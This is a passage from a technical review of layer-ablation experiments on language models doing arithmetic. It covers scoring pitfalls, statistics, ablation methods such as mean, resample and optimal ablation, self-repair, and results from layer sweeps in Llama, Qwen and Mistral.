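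Ablation can correct many of a model's wrong answers. Sovrano and colleagues replaced single MLP output values in Qwen2-7B with averages and counted both the answers that became wrong and those that became right. For 72.8% of the arithmetic problems that the intact model got wrong, at least one of the replacements they had singled out produced the right answer. They tried many replacements, so some of these corrections may have been luck. On logic problems, *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) found that small changes to the wording barely changed accuracy, even though individual answers kept switching between right and wrong. Reporting both kinds of change reveals this switching even when accuracy stays stable.

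Faithfulness is useful when models start from different accuracies, which is why Mamidanna and colleagues used it. But it introduces a selection effect, because many of the problems a model gets right at a hard level are ones it only narrowly gets right. Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 95% and its closest rival 3% on an easy problem, but 40% and 35% on a hard one. If an ablation halves the odds of the correct token against its rival in both cases, the model still gets the easy problem right but gets the hard one wrong. Faithfulness then falls only at the hard level, even though the ablation reduced the odds by the same factor at both levels.

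One of Mamidanna and colleagues' results may reflect this. The intact Llama-3-8B solved 29.6% of problems of the form A − B + C, and their reduced version had a faithfulness of 31.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 97.7% of these problems, the same design had a faithfulness of 96.7%. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B may have used an inconsistent method on these problems. Another possible explanation is that its correct answers were only narrowly correct, and both could be true.

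Low accuracy doesn't always lead to low faithfulness, though. The older model Pythia solved only 13.1% of their multiplications, yet the reduced version they built for it had a faithfulness of 78.0%, higher than the 71.0% for Llama-3-8B, which solved 93.7%. The comparison isn't clean because the reduced versions kept different layers. Pythia may also have solved mainly very easy products, such as those with 0 or 1 as an operand. Selection can therefore make a level look more fragile or less fragile than it is.

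Researchers can check for this by reporting ordinary accuracy next to faithfulness and comparing problems on which the intact model was about equally confident. They can also measure faithfulness after a harmless change, such as a slightly different prompt. If faithfulness at the hard level already drops to 70% after such a change, a drop to 65% after removing a layer is weak evidence that the layer matters.

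### Wrong numbers and wrong formats

An altered model can multiply correctly and still fail an exact-match test. Most experiments use a parser, a short program that extracts the answer from the output, and different parsers can extract different answers from the same output.

| Output for 47 × 86 | Whole output must be 4042 | Take the first number | Take the last number | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
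| 4,042 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Correct product with a comma |
| 4042. 47 × 87 = 4089 | wrong | right | wrong | Correct product, then more text |
| 47 × 86 = 4042 | wrong | wrong | right | Repeated prompt, then correct product |
| four thousand and forty-two | wrong | wrong | wrong | Correct product in words |
| 404 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Truncated number |
| 4032 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Wrong number |

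These parsers treat a comma as the end of a number. Suppose that removing layer 30 makes a model write commas in numbers of four or more digits and changes nothing else. Accuracy on four-digit products would fall to zero, while accuracy on three-digit products would stay the same. The sweep would seem to show that only the harder problems depend on this late layer, even though the parser caused the entire drop.

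Shrestha and colleagues found a less extreme case in Mistral-7B. Without layer 24, the model gave a valid response followed by rambling text. Its score on math and coding tasks did not drop, but a parser that took the last number in the output could have made this layer look critical for arithmetic.

In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), researchers damaged parts of two models and took the first number in an eight-token reply as the answer. They asked for the number alone as the first word, so this parser is reasonable, although it would mark a model wrong for repeating the problem first. They used only one-digit products. One model scored 50% on two-digit products before any damage, which they considered uninterpretable. That judgment seems too strict for multiplication, since a model is very unlikely to guess the right product, but the concern would be fair if many of the failures came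 from the format.

The researchers also had the damaged models continue passages from Wikipedia, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the intact model's. This detects damage to text generation that an arithmetic score could miss.

A tight token limit can have the same effect if an ablation makes the output longer. Sovrano and colleagues allowed six new tokens. The largest product in their set, 299 × 299 = 89401, takes five tokens in Qwen, so two extra tokens before the number would cut off its last digit.

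Excluding unfinished answers can hide damage from an ablation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* excludes responses that reach its 2,048-token limit without ending. If 40 of 100 outputs in an ablation experiment ran past the limit and 54 of the remaining 60 were right, this rule would give an accuracy of 90%, although only 54 of the 100 problems had a finished, correct answer. It is better to keep every problem in the total and report wrong numbers, unusable formats and unfinished answers separately.

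### Checking the answer key and the outputs

Errors in the answer key can also make a layer look critical when it isn't. If a script shuffles the problems before the run without layer 20 but doesn't shuffle the key, nearly every answer in that run will be marked wrong. If the key is made from the intact model's outputs, correct answers can be counted as damage from removing a layer. This happens if, for example, the intact model wrote 4032 and the altered model gives the correct answer, 4042.

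The best protection is to compute the product from the operands in the prompt, using exact integer multiplication, each time the program scores an answer. The researcher can then test the parser on outputs like those in the table above. Running the intact model again at the end of the sweep is another check, since its accuracy should match the first run if the setup hasn't changed.

Reading a sample of outputs catches errors that these checks miss. If 10% of the outputs have some unexpected form, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. The sample should cover the intact model, every layer that appears critical and a few that don't. A separate sample should cover outputs that the parser couldn't read.

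### Sampling error across 128 comparisons

Even with perfect scoring, some differences between layers will come from the choice of problems. If a model gets ten out of twenty problems right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 30% to 70%. If the model scores 40% with one layer removed and 60% with another removed, on twenty problems each, the two removals may have the same effect. A score of zero out of twenty is compatible with a true accuracy as high as about 17%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that small GPT-3 models that seemed unable to do arithmetic performed above chance when tested on more problems.

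Testing many layers can also produce false positives. A sweep of 32 layers at four difficulty levels makes 128 comparisons with the intact model. If no layer had any effect, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about six of them. If the flagged layers differed between levels, a researcher might conclude that harder problems depend on different layers, when the differences were due to chance.

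The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 128, or about 0.0004. *Beyond Surface Forms* applies this correction across models and also treats only changes above 5% as practically meaningful. A minimum effect size makes sense for layer sweeps too, because with enough problems even a trivial drop can pass a statistical test.

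When every run uses the same problems, the test can compare how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. If removing the layer made neither change more likely than the other, the two counts should be about equal. With 12 answers lost and 2 gained, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold but not the corrected one. With 30 lost and 5 gained, the probability is about 0.002%, which is below both.

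The Bonferroni correction is strict and can miss layers with moderate effects. Sovrano and colleagues found that a much more conservative correction across their whole search made the search substantially less effective, so they used the same 5% level for each group of values they tested. A looser threshold is reasonable for finding candidates if the researcher then retests them on new problems.

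## Choosing how to remove a layer

A drop in accuracy that holds up on new problems may still come from how the researcher removed the layer. Later layers need a vector as input, so every ablation replaces the missing output with something, even if it is only zeros. The choice of replacement can determine whether researchers find anything. Mamidanna and colleagues, for example, found their reduced model with only one of the five replacements they tried.

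### What to put in the layer's place

We can call the sum of a layer's attention and MLP outputs its update:

u(l) = a(l) + m(l) = h(l+1) − h(l)

In the table, x is the problem the model is solving and t is a token position. Each formula gives the stream that layer l passes on at that position.

| Intervention | Stream passed on |
|---|---|
| None | h(l) + u(l) |
| Skip the layer | h(l) |
| Zero the attention output | h(l) + MLP(Norm(h(l))) |
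| Zero the MLP output | h(l) + a(l) |
| Average (mean ablation) | h(l) + the mean of u(l) at t over many problems |
| Value from another problem (resample ablation) | h(l) + u(l) at t from a randomly chosen problem |
| Token-conditioned average | h(l) + the mean of u(l) at t over prompts with the same token as x at t |
| Best constant (optimal ablation) | h(l) + the fixed vector that does the least damage |

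Skipping a layer is the same as zeroing both its attention output and its MLP output. Zeroing only the attention output, a(l), also changes the MLP output, because the MLP then runs on a residual stream that lacks a(l). A drop in accuracy could come from either change. Zeroing only the MLP output doesn't change that layer's attention output.

Mean ablation requires researchers to choose which problems to average over. If they use a single difficulty level, the average retains what those problems have in common, such as having a four-digit answer. If they pool several levels, the average fits the most numerous level best, which may make performance on the others seem to depend on the layer more than it does. Researchers who compare levels should therefore say which average they used, and ideally try both.

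A token-conditioned average keeps the identity of the token at each position and removes information about the rest of the problem. In Llama, the 86 in "47 × 86 =" is one token, so the average at that position comes from prompts such as "23 × 86 =" and "61 × 86 =". It still carries the 86 but no longer depends on the 47. Replacing the layer's output at the 47 changes nothing, because later tokens can't affect that output and it is therefore the same in every prompt that starts with 47. The equals sign is the same token in every prompt, so the token-conditioned average there is the same as the ordinary average for that position.

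Resample ablation replaces a layer's output with a vector the layer produced for a different problem. For multiplication, it's easy to find a closely matched problem, such as 53 × 29, with operands of the same length and the same wording around them.

### Damage from unnatural values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can lower performance. One is deletion, where later layers lose information about the problem that they would have used. The other is "spoofing", where the replacement inserts misleading information. Later layers may then treat the problem as a different one, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training and produce nonsense. Only the drop in performance from deletion is evidence of what the layer contributed to this particular problem.

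The method of removing a layer can matter a lot, as a toy example shows. Suppose that before a late layer runs, the right digit has a score of 1, a wrong digit has 0, and some word has 4. The layer adds 5 to every digit's score, whatever the problem, and the model outputs the token with the highest score.

| Late layer | Right digit | Wrong digit | Word | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 5 | 4 | Right digit |
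| Zeroed | 1 | 0 | 4 | Word |
| Replaced with its average | 6 | 5 | 4 | Right digit |

Zeroing the layer's output makes accuracy collapse. Replacing the output with its average across problems has no effect, because the output is the same on every problem. The model needs this layer to make digits more likely than words, but the layer does no arithmetic. The right digit was already more likely than the wrong one.

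The average works here only if the researcher computes it separately for each position. Suppose the prompt has five tokens and the layer adds 5 to the digits' scores only at the last one. An average over all five positions would add 1, giving scores of 2, 1 and 4, so the model would print the word again.

Now suppose the layer adds 5 to the right digit alone. If all ten digits are equally common, the layer's average output adds 0.5 to each, so the right digit ends with 1.5. The word then outscores it whether the researcher zeroes the layer's output or replaces it with the average. A collapse under averaging is therefore better evidence than a collapse under zeroing that the layer supplies something specific to the problem. It still doesn't show that the layer computed the digit, since the layer might have amplified a lead the digit already had.

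Optimal ablation looks for the constant that causes the least spoofing. Li and Janson define it as:

c* = the constant c that minimises the average of Loss(model with u(l) = c, intact model)

The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's, averaged over the problems. No replacement that is independent of the problem can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Resampling, for instance, amounts to drawing a constant at random, and the average loss over many constants can't be lower than the loss of the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond the minimum must come from spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even at the minimum, because every possible constant might give the later layers slightly misleading information.

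There is no formula for c*, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study model internals, starts from the average and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss stops improving. It minimises the loss on the task, while Li and Janson look for the constant that best matches the intact model. Matching the intact model is the better choice for hard multiplications, because a constant tuned to the right answers could improve the model and so partly hide the damage from removing the layer.

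Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, using sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. They ablated individual attention heads and MLP steps. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was only 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under averaging, so most of the damage that the usual methods measured was avoidable. When they resampled from a prompt that differed only in the names, the loss under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the loss under resampling. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for whole layers of a modern model, but they are a good reason to distrust a collapse that appears only under zeroing.

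A check that takes less compute is to disturb the residual stream by the same amount as the ablation does, while keeping the layer's contribution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in a vision model.

That paper's control disturbances match the ablation in size and position but are unrelated to what the removed block computed. For a layer sweep, the researcher could randomly flip the signs of the numbers in u(l) and add the result to the intact stream. If that hurts multiplication as much as skipping the layer does, the collapse may only show that the model is sensitive to disturbances at that depth.

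### Which tokens and which passes

Researchers also have to decide at which token positions to remove the layer. Removing it at every position eliminates its computation on the operands as well as at the equals sign. Qwen, for example, splits 47 into separate tokens for 4 and 7, so some layer has to combine them, possibly at the position of the 7. Removing that layer only at the equals sign would leave the combination intact. If accuracy collapses when the layer is removed everywhere but not when it is removed only at the equals sign, the model depends on what the layer computes at the earlier tokens.

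The other choice concerns the passes after the first. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, compare several versions:

- Full removal skips layer s while the model reads the prompt and while it generates the answer.
- Prefill-only removal skips layer s while the model reads the prompt, then switches it back on.
- Direct removal subtracts the update u(s) from the input of one later layer l and recomputes only that layer, so that l receives h(l) − u(s).

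For 47 × 86 in Llama, the first answer token, "404", comes from the pass that processes the prompt, so prefill-only removal affects it just as full removal does. The layer is restored for the second token, "2", but that pass still uses what the altered model stored at the prompt positions, and the first token it receives may be wrong. If the whole answer fits into one token, the two methods have the same effect.

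Full removal has a drawback when answers differ in length. In Qwen, the layer is missing on twice as many passes for an eight-digit product as for a four-digit one. Comparing accuracy on the first token avoids this problem.

Prefill-only removal is also easy to implement incorrectly. When the layer is turned back on, its attention step uses values that the same layer should have stored for the prompt tokens, and those values don't exist if the program skipped the layer during prefill. It is safer to run the layer on the prompt and discard its output.

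Direct removal measures only how much layer l uses layer s's update directly. If s is 20 and l is 25, layers 21 to 24 keep their original outputs, including whatever they computed from layer 20's update, so the intervention does not measure any effect that reaches layer 25 through them.

Zhang and colleagues did not use these three interventions to measure accuracy. They measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

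D(s, l) = size of the change in u(l) ÷ original size of u(l)

The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with Qwen3-8B-Base as the main model. Removing middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances, and skipping a layer only during the prompt still changed the computation of later tokens. A large D shows that later layers respond to the removal, but not that the answer changes, so it can't replace an accuracy curve.

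### When later layers make up for the loss

Unnatural values can make a layer look too important. Self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one, has the opposite effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP step at a time by resampling from 15 other prompts, then measured the score of the token the intact model had ranked first. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged over several.

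They compared a layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the token's score if all the later steps keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change when the later steps run on the altered stream, as they do in a layer sweep. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because damage should spread.

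When they ablated the attention step of layer 18, for instance, the attention step of layer 20 contributed more to the score than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP steps, which normally lower the leading token's score, also responded by lowering it less when an attention step had contributed less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in the response.

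If later layers compensate for a removed layer, an exact-match score can miss that layer's contribution completely. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the gap between the right digit and its closest rival, and the gap in the intact model is 1.5. Without compensation, removing the layer would leave a gap of −0.5 and a wrong answer. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the gap shrinks by only 0.6, to 0.9, and the answer stays right. So if removing a layer doesn't lower accuracy, the model can solve these problems without it, but the layer may still contribute when it is present.

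The 70% figure comes from factual recall in one model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

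Perhaps 30% of the self-repair they measured came from normalisation. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the final normalisation scales up everything that remains. In Pythia-160M, zeroing one head in the last layer could raise the score of the correct token, even though the head had been contributing to it. This kind of repair affects probabilities but hardly affects exact match, because rescaling multiplies all the scores by the same factor and so can't put a right digit back ahead of a wrong one.

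Papers also disagree about how much of the remaining repair is a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some later components constantly oppose earlier ones, and that removing the earlier component simply ends this opposition. To try to separate the two effects, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL. It measured 0.97 units of repair in the answer's lead, of which 0.51 came from the remaining components contributing more. The end of opposition therefore seems to explain only part of the repair. In a layer sweep, either effect makes the drop in accuracy understate what the layer was contributing.

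One way to look for hidden backups is to remove components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures a candidate's effect twice, with a chosen set of components present and with that set removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. Suppose accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 88% without layer 20, 87% without layer 23 and 30% without both. Removing layer 23 lowers accuracy by 3 points when layer 20 is present and by 58 points when it isn't, so layer 23 may be a backup for layer 20.

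We can't settle this from accuracy alone, however. If the right digit leads by 1.0 and each of two layers contributes 0.6 of that lead, the answer stays right when either layer is removed and becomes wrong when both are, even though neither layer changed its behaviour. Measuring the lead would show that the two losses add up. Effects on accuracy can also overlap. Sovrano and colleagues describe groups of MLP output values in which replacing one value makes most of the answers wrong, so replacing the others adds little.

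Backups do occur in arithmetic. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3-8B on 99 sums of the form A + B + C that the intact model got right. Three attention heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 16, carry information about C to the last token. Zeroing the main one lowered accuracy from 100% to 74.7%. Zeroing only the second lowered accuracy to 98.0%, but zeroing both lowered it to 41.4%. Zeroing all three lowered it to 12.1%, even though zeroing the third alone caused no drop, so ablating heads one at a time would have made the third look irrelevant.

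### Several tests on the same late components

Khan and colleagues were testing whether AI agents can explain the parts of a model. To write reference answers for grading the agents, they applied several tests to the same late components, so their annotations are useful for comparing methods. The table covers the MLP steps of three late layers out of 32. For patching, they changed one operand, copied the MLP output from the changed problem into the original run, and counted how often the model switched to the changed problem's answer. The last column shows how often the correct answer was among the top five tokens when they applied the logit lens to the MLP output alone.

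| MLP step | Accuracy, zeroed | Accuracy, token-conditioned average | Answers switched by patching | Answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 73.7% | 80.8% | 24% to 27% | 5.1% |
| Layer 29 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 39.4% |
| Layer 31 | 99.0% | 100% | 0% | 56.6% |

Layer 20's MLP step affects the answer under all three interventions, while the other two steps barely affect it. Patching also shows that layer 20's output depends on the operands, with about the same effect for A, B and C. A constant boost to all numbers, like the one in the toy case, would not depend on the operands.

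The two methods give different estimates of how much layer 20 matters. Zeroing it makes the model fail 26 of the 99 problems, and using the token-conditioned average makes it fail 19. Zeroing may have done extra damage by introducing unnatural values, or the average may have preserved some information about the operands. A difference of seven problems is too small to say much about either explanation.

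By contrast, the logit lens gives the strongest signal for layer 31, which can be removed with little effect, and almost none for layer 20. Layer 31's signal is also unspecific, because its MLP step raises the scores of the individual operands and of sums such as A + B nearly as much as the score of the answer. This resembles the toy layer, except that here the model gets the right answer without the boost. Layer 29's signal is more specific to the answer, and patching that layer raised the score of the changed answer, though never enough to switch the output. Since zeroing tests only one step at a time, layer 29 could still be adding to the correct answer's lead without being necessary to keep it ahead.

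Two late attention heads, in layers 26 and 28, show the same mismatch. Their outputs often point to the correct answer, but they attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and removing either one left accuracy at 100%. One of the agents, Gemini-3.1-Pro, described seven of the ten components wrongly, often because it took a logit-lens signal like this as proof that the component affected the answer.

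These results all concern addition and cover only single steps and heads. Zeroing a whole layer also removes its attention step, so the same three layers could rank differently in a sweep.

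## What removing whole layers does to arithmetic

Several research groups have removed whole layers from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the effect on arithmetic. Most used word problems, and none tested multi-digit multiplication separately, so their results are only indirect evidence about problems like 47 × 86. The results show which layers are critical in each model and how specific the damage is to arithmetic.

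### Word problems in Llama, Qwen and Mistral

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28. They set all of the layer's attention and MLP weights to zero, which has the same effect as skipping it, and let the altered model write out its reasoning. They tested maths with 1,000 problems from GSM8K and the 500 problems of MATH500, which covers seven branches of mathematics. For comparison, they tested factual recall with 1,000 questions from TriviaQA.

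Layer 23 was critical in Qwen, as were layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing a critical layer cut maths accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%. That range presumably excludes the earliest layers, because Qwen could not produce coherent text without layer 1, and Llama could not without its first two layers.

Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on maths. The same layers were critical in all four versions and at every difficulty level of MATH500. Which layers are critical therefore seems to be set during pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and not changed by later training.

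They also removed the attention step and the MLP step separately. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both steps contributed to the drop. In Llama's layer 18, removing attention did little, but removing the MLP step did about as much damage as removing the whole layer. Only attention moves information between tokens, so layer 18 probably processes information that has already reached the right position.

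The altered models still wrote fluently, and their mistakes look like miscalculations. One problem was to find how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly found a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, then wrote that 120 ÷ 0.4 is 2400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama wrote that 20 ÷ 8 is 4 and that 480 ÷ 60 is 96, but correctly wrote that 120 × 4 is 480. These are single examples, so they don't show that removing a layer harms division more than multiplication.

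To look for a reason why the critical layers matter, Nepal and colleagues grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their vectors and compared the groups at each layer with those at layer 0. On maths, the groups had changed most around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, which include the critical layers. They suggest that these layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. They call this analysis exploratory, and the evidence is weak because they used one prompt per subject and both ranges include layers whose removal did less damage.

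*When Less is More*, a January 2026 blog post, repeats the GSM8K sweep on Llama 3.1 8B and adds Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers. Each run used 100 problems, gave the model five worked examples and required an exact numerical answer. The post also reports perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows some of the Llama results.

| Layer removed from Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K accuracy | Increase in perplexity |
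|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | (15.31 in the intact model) |
| 1 | 0% | 19,103 |
| 11 | 22% | 0.74 |
| 13 | 10% | 1.58 |
| 15 | 11% | 1.89 |
| 18 | 10% | 2.76 |
| 27 | 49% | 2.48 |
| 28 | 59% | 2.00 |
| 31 | 2% | 44.73 |

Layers 15 and 18 are critical here too, along with layer 13. Accuracy was lowest when one of these three was removed, falling from 48% to 10% or 11%. That is a relative drop of 77% to 79%, which fits the range Nepal and colleagues give. But calling two or three layers critical hides how much the model depends on the others in its first half. Removing any one of layers 2 to 18 lowered accuracy by at least 14 points, while removing any one of layers 19 to 29 lowered it by at most 8.

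Removing layer 28 appeared to raise accuracy by 11 points, and the post suggests that layers 22 to 29 interfere with mathematical reasoning. The figures offer little support for this. When these eight layers were removed one at a time, accuracy averaged 50%, against 48% for the intact model. If the true accuracy were 50% in all eight cases, the best of eight independent runs of 100 problems would still score about 57% on average. The post's 95% interval for the layer 28 result, −3 to +25 points, includes zero. A safer conclusion is that removing any one of these late layers does little or no harm to Llama's GSM8K score.

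Mistral's curve has no such clear shape. The intact model scored 37%. Apart from layers 0 and 1, removing layers 17, 20 and 11 individually did the most damage, leaving scores of 13%, 16% and 17%. With 100 problems per run, those three are too close to rank. Removing any one of layers 22 to 29 left an average score of 31%, so late layers seem to matter somewhat more in Mistral than in Llama. The last layer matters less, since Mistral scored 40% without layer 31.

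### Bare arithmetic problems

A model can fail a word problem because it misreads the question, picks the wrong operation, loses track of its written steps or miscalculates. Small losses in accuracy also compound over several steps, as they do over the digits of a long product. If removing a layer lowers the accuracy of each calculation from 99% to 80%, accuracy on a problem with five calculations falls from 95% to 33%, while accuracy on a trivia question with the same loss falls only from 99% to 80%. Compounding could explain much of the contrast between maths and factual recall even if the layer did nothing special for arithmetic. The TriviaQA scoring was also more lenient, accepting any response that contained the right answer.

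A bare problem with a one-token answer avoids most of these complications. Shrestha and colleagues used both kinds of test on instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In the written solutions, they found frequent miscalculations after removing deeper layers from Qwen or middle layers from Llama. One altered model wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 instead of 192, and then that 364 × 7 is 2448 instead of 2548.

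Removing layers near the middle of Llama also substantially lowered accuracy and the probability of the right digit on the 200 bare arithmetic problems, which require no written reasoning. These drops corresponded to those on GSM8K, which suggests that miscalculation causes a good part of the failures on word problems.

However, the intact Llama solved only about 60% of these problems, which is low for single-digit arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B solved nearly all of the A − B + C problems that Mamidanna and colleagues used. The parentheses in problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, or the wording of the prompt, may have made the test harder. A layer that helps the model read parentheses could then look critical for arithmetic. The numbers are also too small to test the carrying that long multiplication requires.

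Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of the layers at once. Average accuracy on the bare problems fell to 29% across three model families, compared with 10% for guessing a digit. Retraining the pruned models on answers written by the intact models restored only part of the loss. In a separate test, they retrained pruned models on GSM8K, which raised Llama's score from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

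Retraining helps show whether removing a layer lowers accuracy mainly because later layers receive unnatural values, or because the layer contributed something the others can't easily replace. In the first case, the later layers can learn to adjust, and accuracy should recover. Llama regained much of the accuracy it lost on GSM8K. The remaining loss is better evidence for the second explanation, although longer retraining might have reduced it. On the bare problems, a released version of Llama with half its layers removed scored only 13% after nearly 100 billion tokens of further training, against 58% for the original.

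### A multiple-choice test with little room to fall

Song and colleagues found much smaller effects when they tested Llama 3.1 8B on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems. They scored the model in two ways, both based on the probabilities it assigned to the options. Removing a layer lowered one score by at most 6 points and the other by at most 8. The losses extended from the early layers into the middle, and no layer stood out as critical. On GSM8K, where the model had to write its solution, removing some early or middle layers from Llama or a distilled version of it lowered the score by 60 points or more.

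MathQA scores probably couldn't fall far enough to show a collapse. Llama can't write coherent text without layer 0 or layer 1, yet no removal lowered its MathQA score by more than 8 points. Assuming the sweep included those two layers, the intact model scored at most 8 points above a model that could barely process language. Removing a layer essential for arithmetic couldn't have caused a large drop on this test either, so the small effects on MathQA are compatible with the large ones on GSM8K.

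Song and colleagues also tested layer removal across Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on GSM8K. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 did the most damage, lowering the score by more than 50 points in the worst cases. The pattern was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. Layer 23 is about two-thirds of the way through this model but five-sixths of the way through Qwen 2.5 7B, so the two layers aren't counterparts. Layer 35 is the last layer, and removing certain single attention heads from it lowered the score by about 60 points.

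### Late layers that every task needs

A large drop when the last layer is removed may have little to do with arithmetic. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in older models, mainly from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and compared the predictions with the originals on a million tokens of ordinary text. The models retained 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and the middle layers were especially robust. But deleting the first layer was catastrophic, and deleting the last one also broke the models.

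Lad and colleagues propose that the second half of a model turns features of the text into candidates for the next token, and that the last few layers sharpen the choice among them. They found most of the single MLP units that raise the probabilities of particular tokens about 85% of the way through the model's layers. In the last few layers, units that lower probabilities outnumbered them. Every task requires predicting a next token, so damage to these layers can ruin performance on arithmetic and other tasks alike.

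Llama's layer 31 fits this account. Removing it reduced GSM8K accuracy to 2% but also roughly quadrupled perplexity, so the layer probably doesn't specialise in arithmetic. Mistral's layer 31 doesn't fit, since Mistral scored as well without it. Lad and colleagues found a similar difference between older model families: swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of Pythia models but largely preserved those of GPT-2 models.

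Most layers can look dispensable in tests on ordinary text and multiple-choice questions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any layer except the first barely raised perplexity. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2025), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed blocks of layers and briefly retrained the models. According to a summary from Zyphra, an AI company, Llama-2-70B could lose nearly half its layers before its multiple-choice scores fell significantly.

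Removing layers harms written maths and code more than it harms classification. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and retrained the model, it kept nearly 90% of its original performance on classification tests but only 63.4% on tests that required it to write an answer.

### Is the damage specific to arithmetic?

Removing some of the layers that matter for maths also harms programming. When Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time, the loss of certain layers sharply reduced accuracy on both GSM8K and HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. News summaries stayed about as good unless the removal damaged text generation in general. Removing layer 23 from Qwen ruined its maths and sharply increased mismatched brackets in its code. One program from an altered model closed a square bracket with a round one.

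Layer 23 may therefore do something that arithmetic and code share. Both often require one exact token at a given position, while a word in a summary can usually be replaced with another. Layer 23 is also about 85% of the way through Qwen's layers. In other models, Lad and colleagues found most of the units that promote particular tokens at that depth. Neither group tested whether layer 23 has this role.

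Even if removing layers lowers accuracy more on arithmetic than on every other task, arithmetic may just be more fragile. A two-way dissociation would rule out that explanation. It requires that, in the same model, removing one layer harms arithmetic but spares a comparison task, while removing another harms the comparison task but spares arithmetic. Greater fragility could explain the first result but not the second. The two tasks should have similar starting accuracies, and the researcher would have to remove both layers in the same way.

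Nepal and colleagues found layers that matter much more for maths than for trivia, but none that matters for trivia and not for maths. Their June 2025 abstract says that factual recall has no critical layers. The later conference abstract of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* makes only the safer claim that performance drops on factual recall are smaller.

In *When Less is More*, removing layer 11 from Llama lowered GSM8K accuracy by 26 points but raised perplexity by only 0.74. Removing layer 27 left GSM8K accuracy almost unchanged but raised perplexity by 2.48, and the other removals between layers 22 and 29 suggest that this result isn't a fluke. These results separate solving word problems from predicting ordinary text, but they don't isolate arithmetic. A layer could matter for word problems because it helps the model follow a long chain of reasoning,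 without contributing to any calculation.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared arithmetic with language tasks in both directions, using circuits instead of whole layers. A circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and MLP steps that together support a task. They tested five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families and selected the 2.5% of connections that mattered most for each task. The arithmetic problems had three terms joined by addition, subtraction or multiplication, such as 2 × 12 + 3.

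To test a circuit, they ran the model on one problem but replaced the values on all connections outside the circuit with values from a second problem. They then measured how much of the correct answer's lead survived:

recovery = (lead with the circuit − lead on the second problem) ÷ (lead in the intact model − lead on the second problem)

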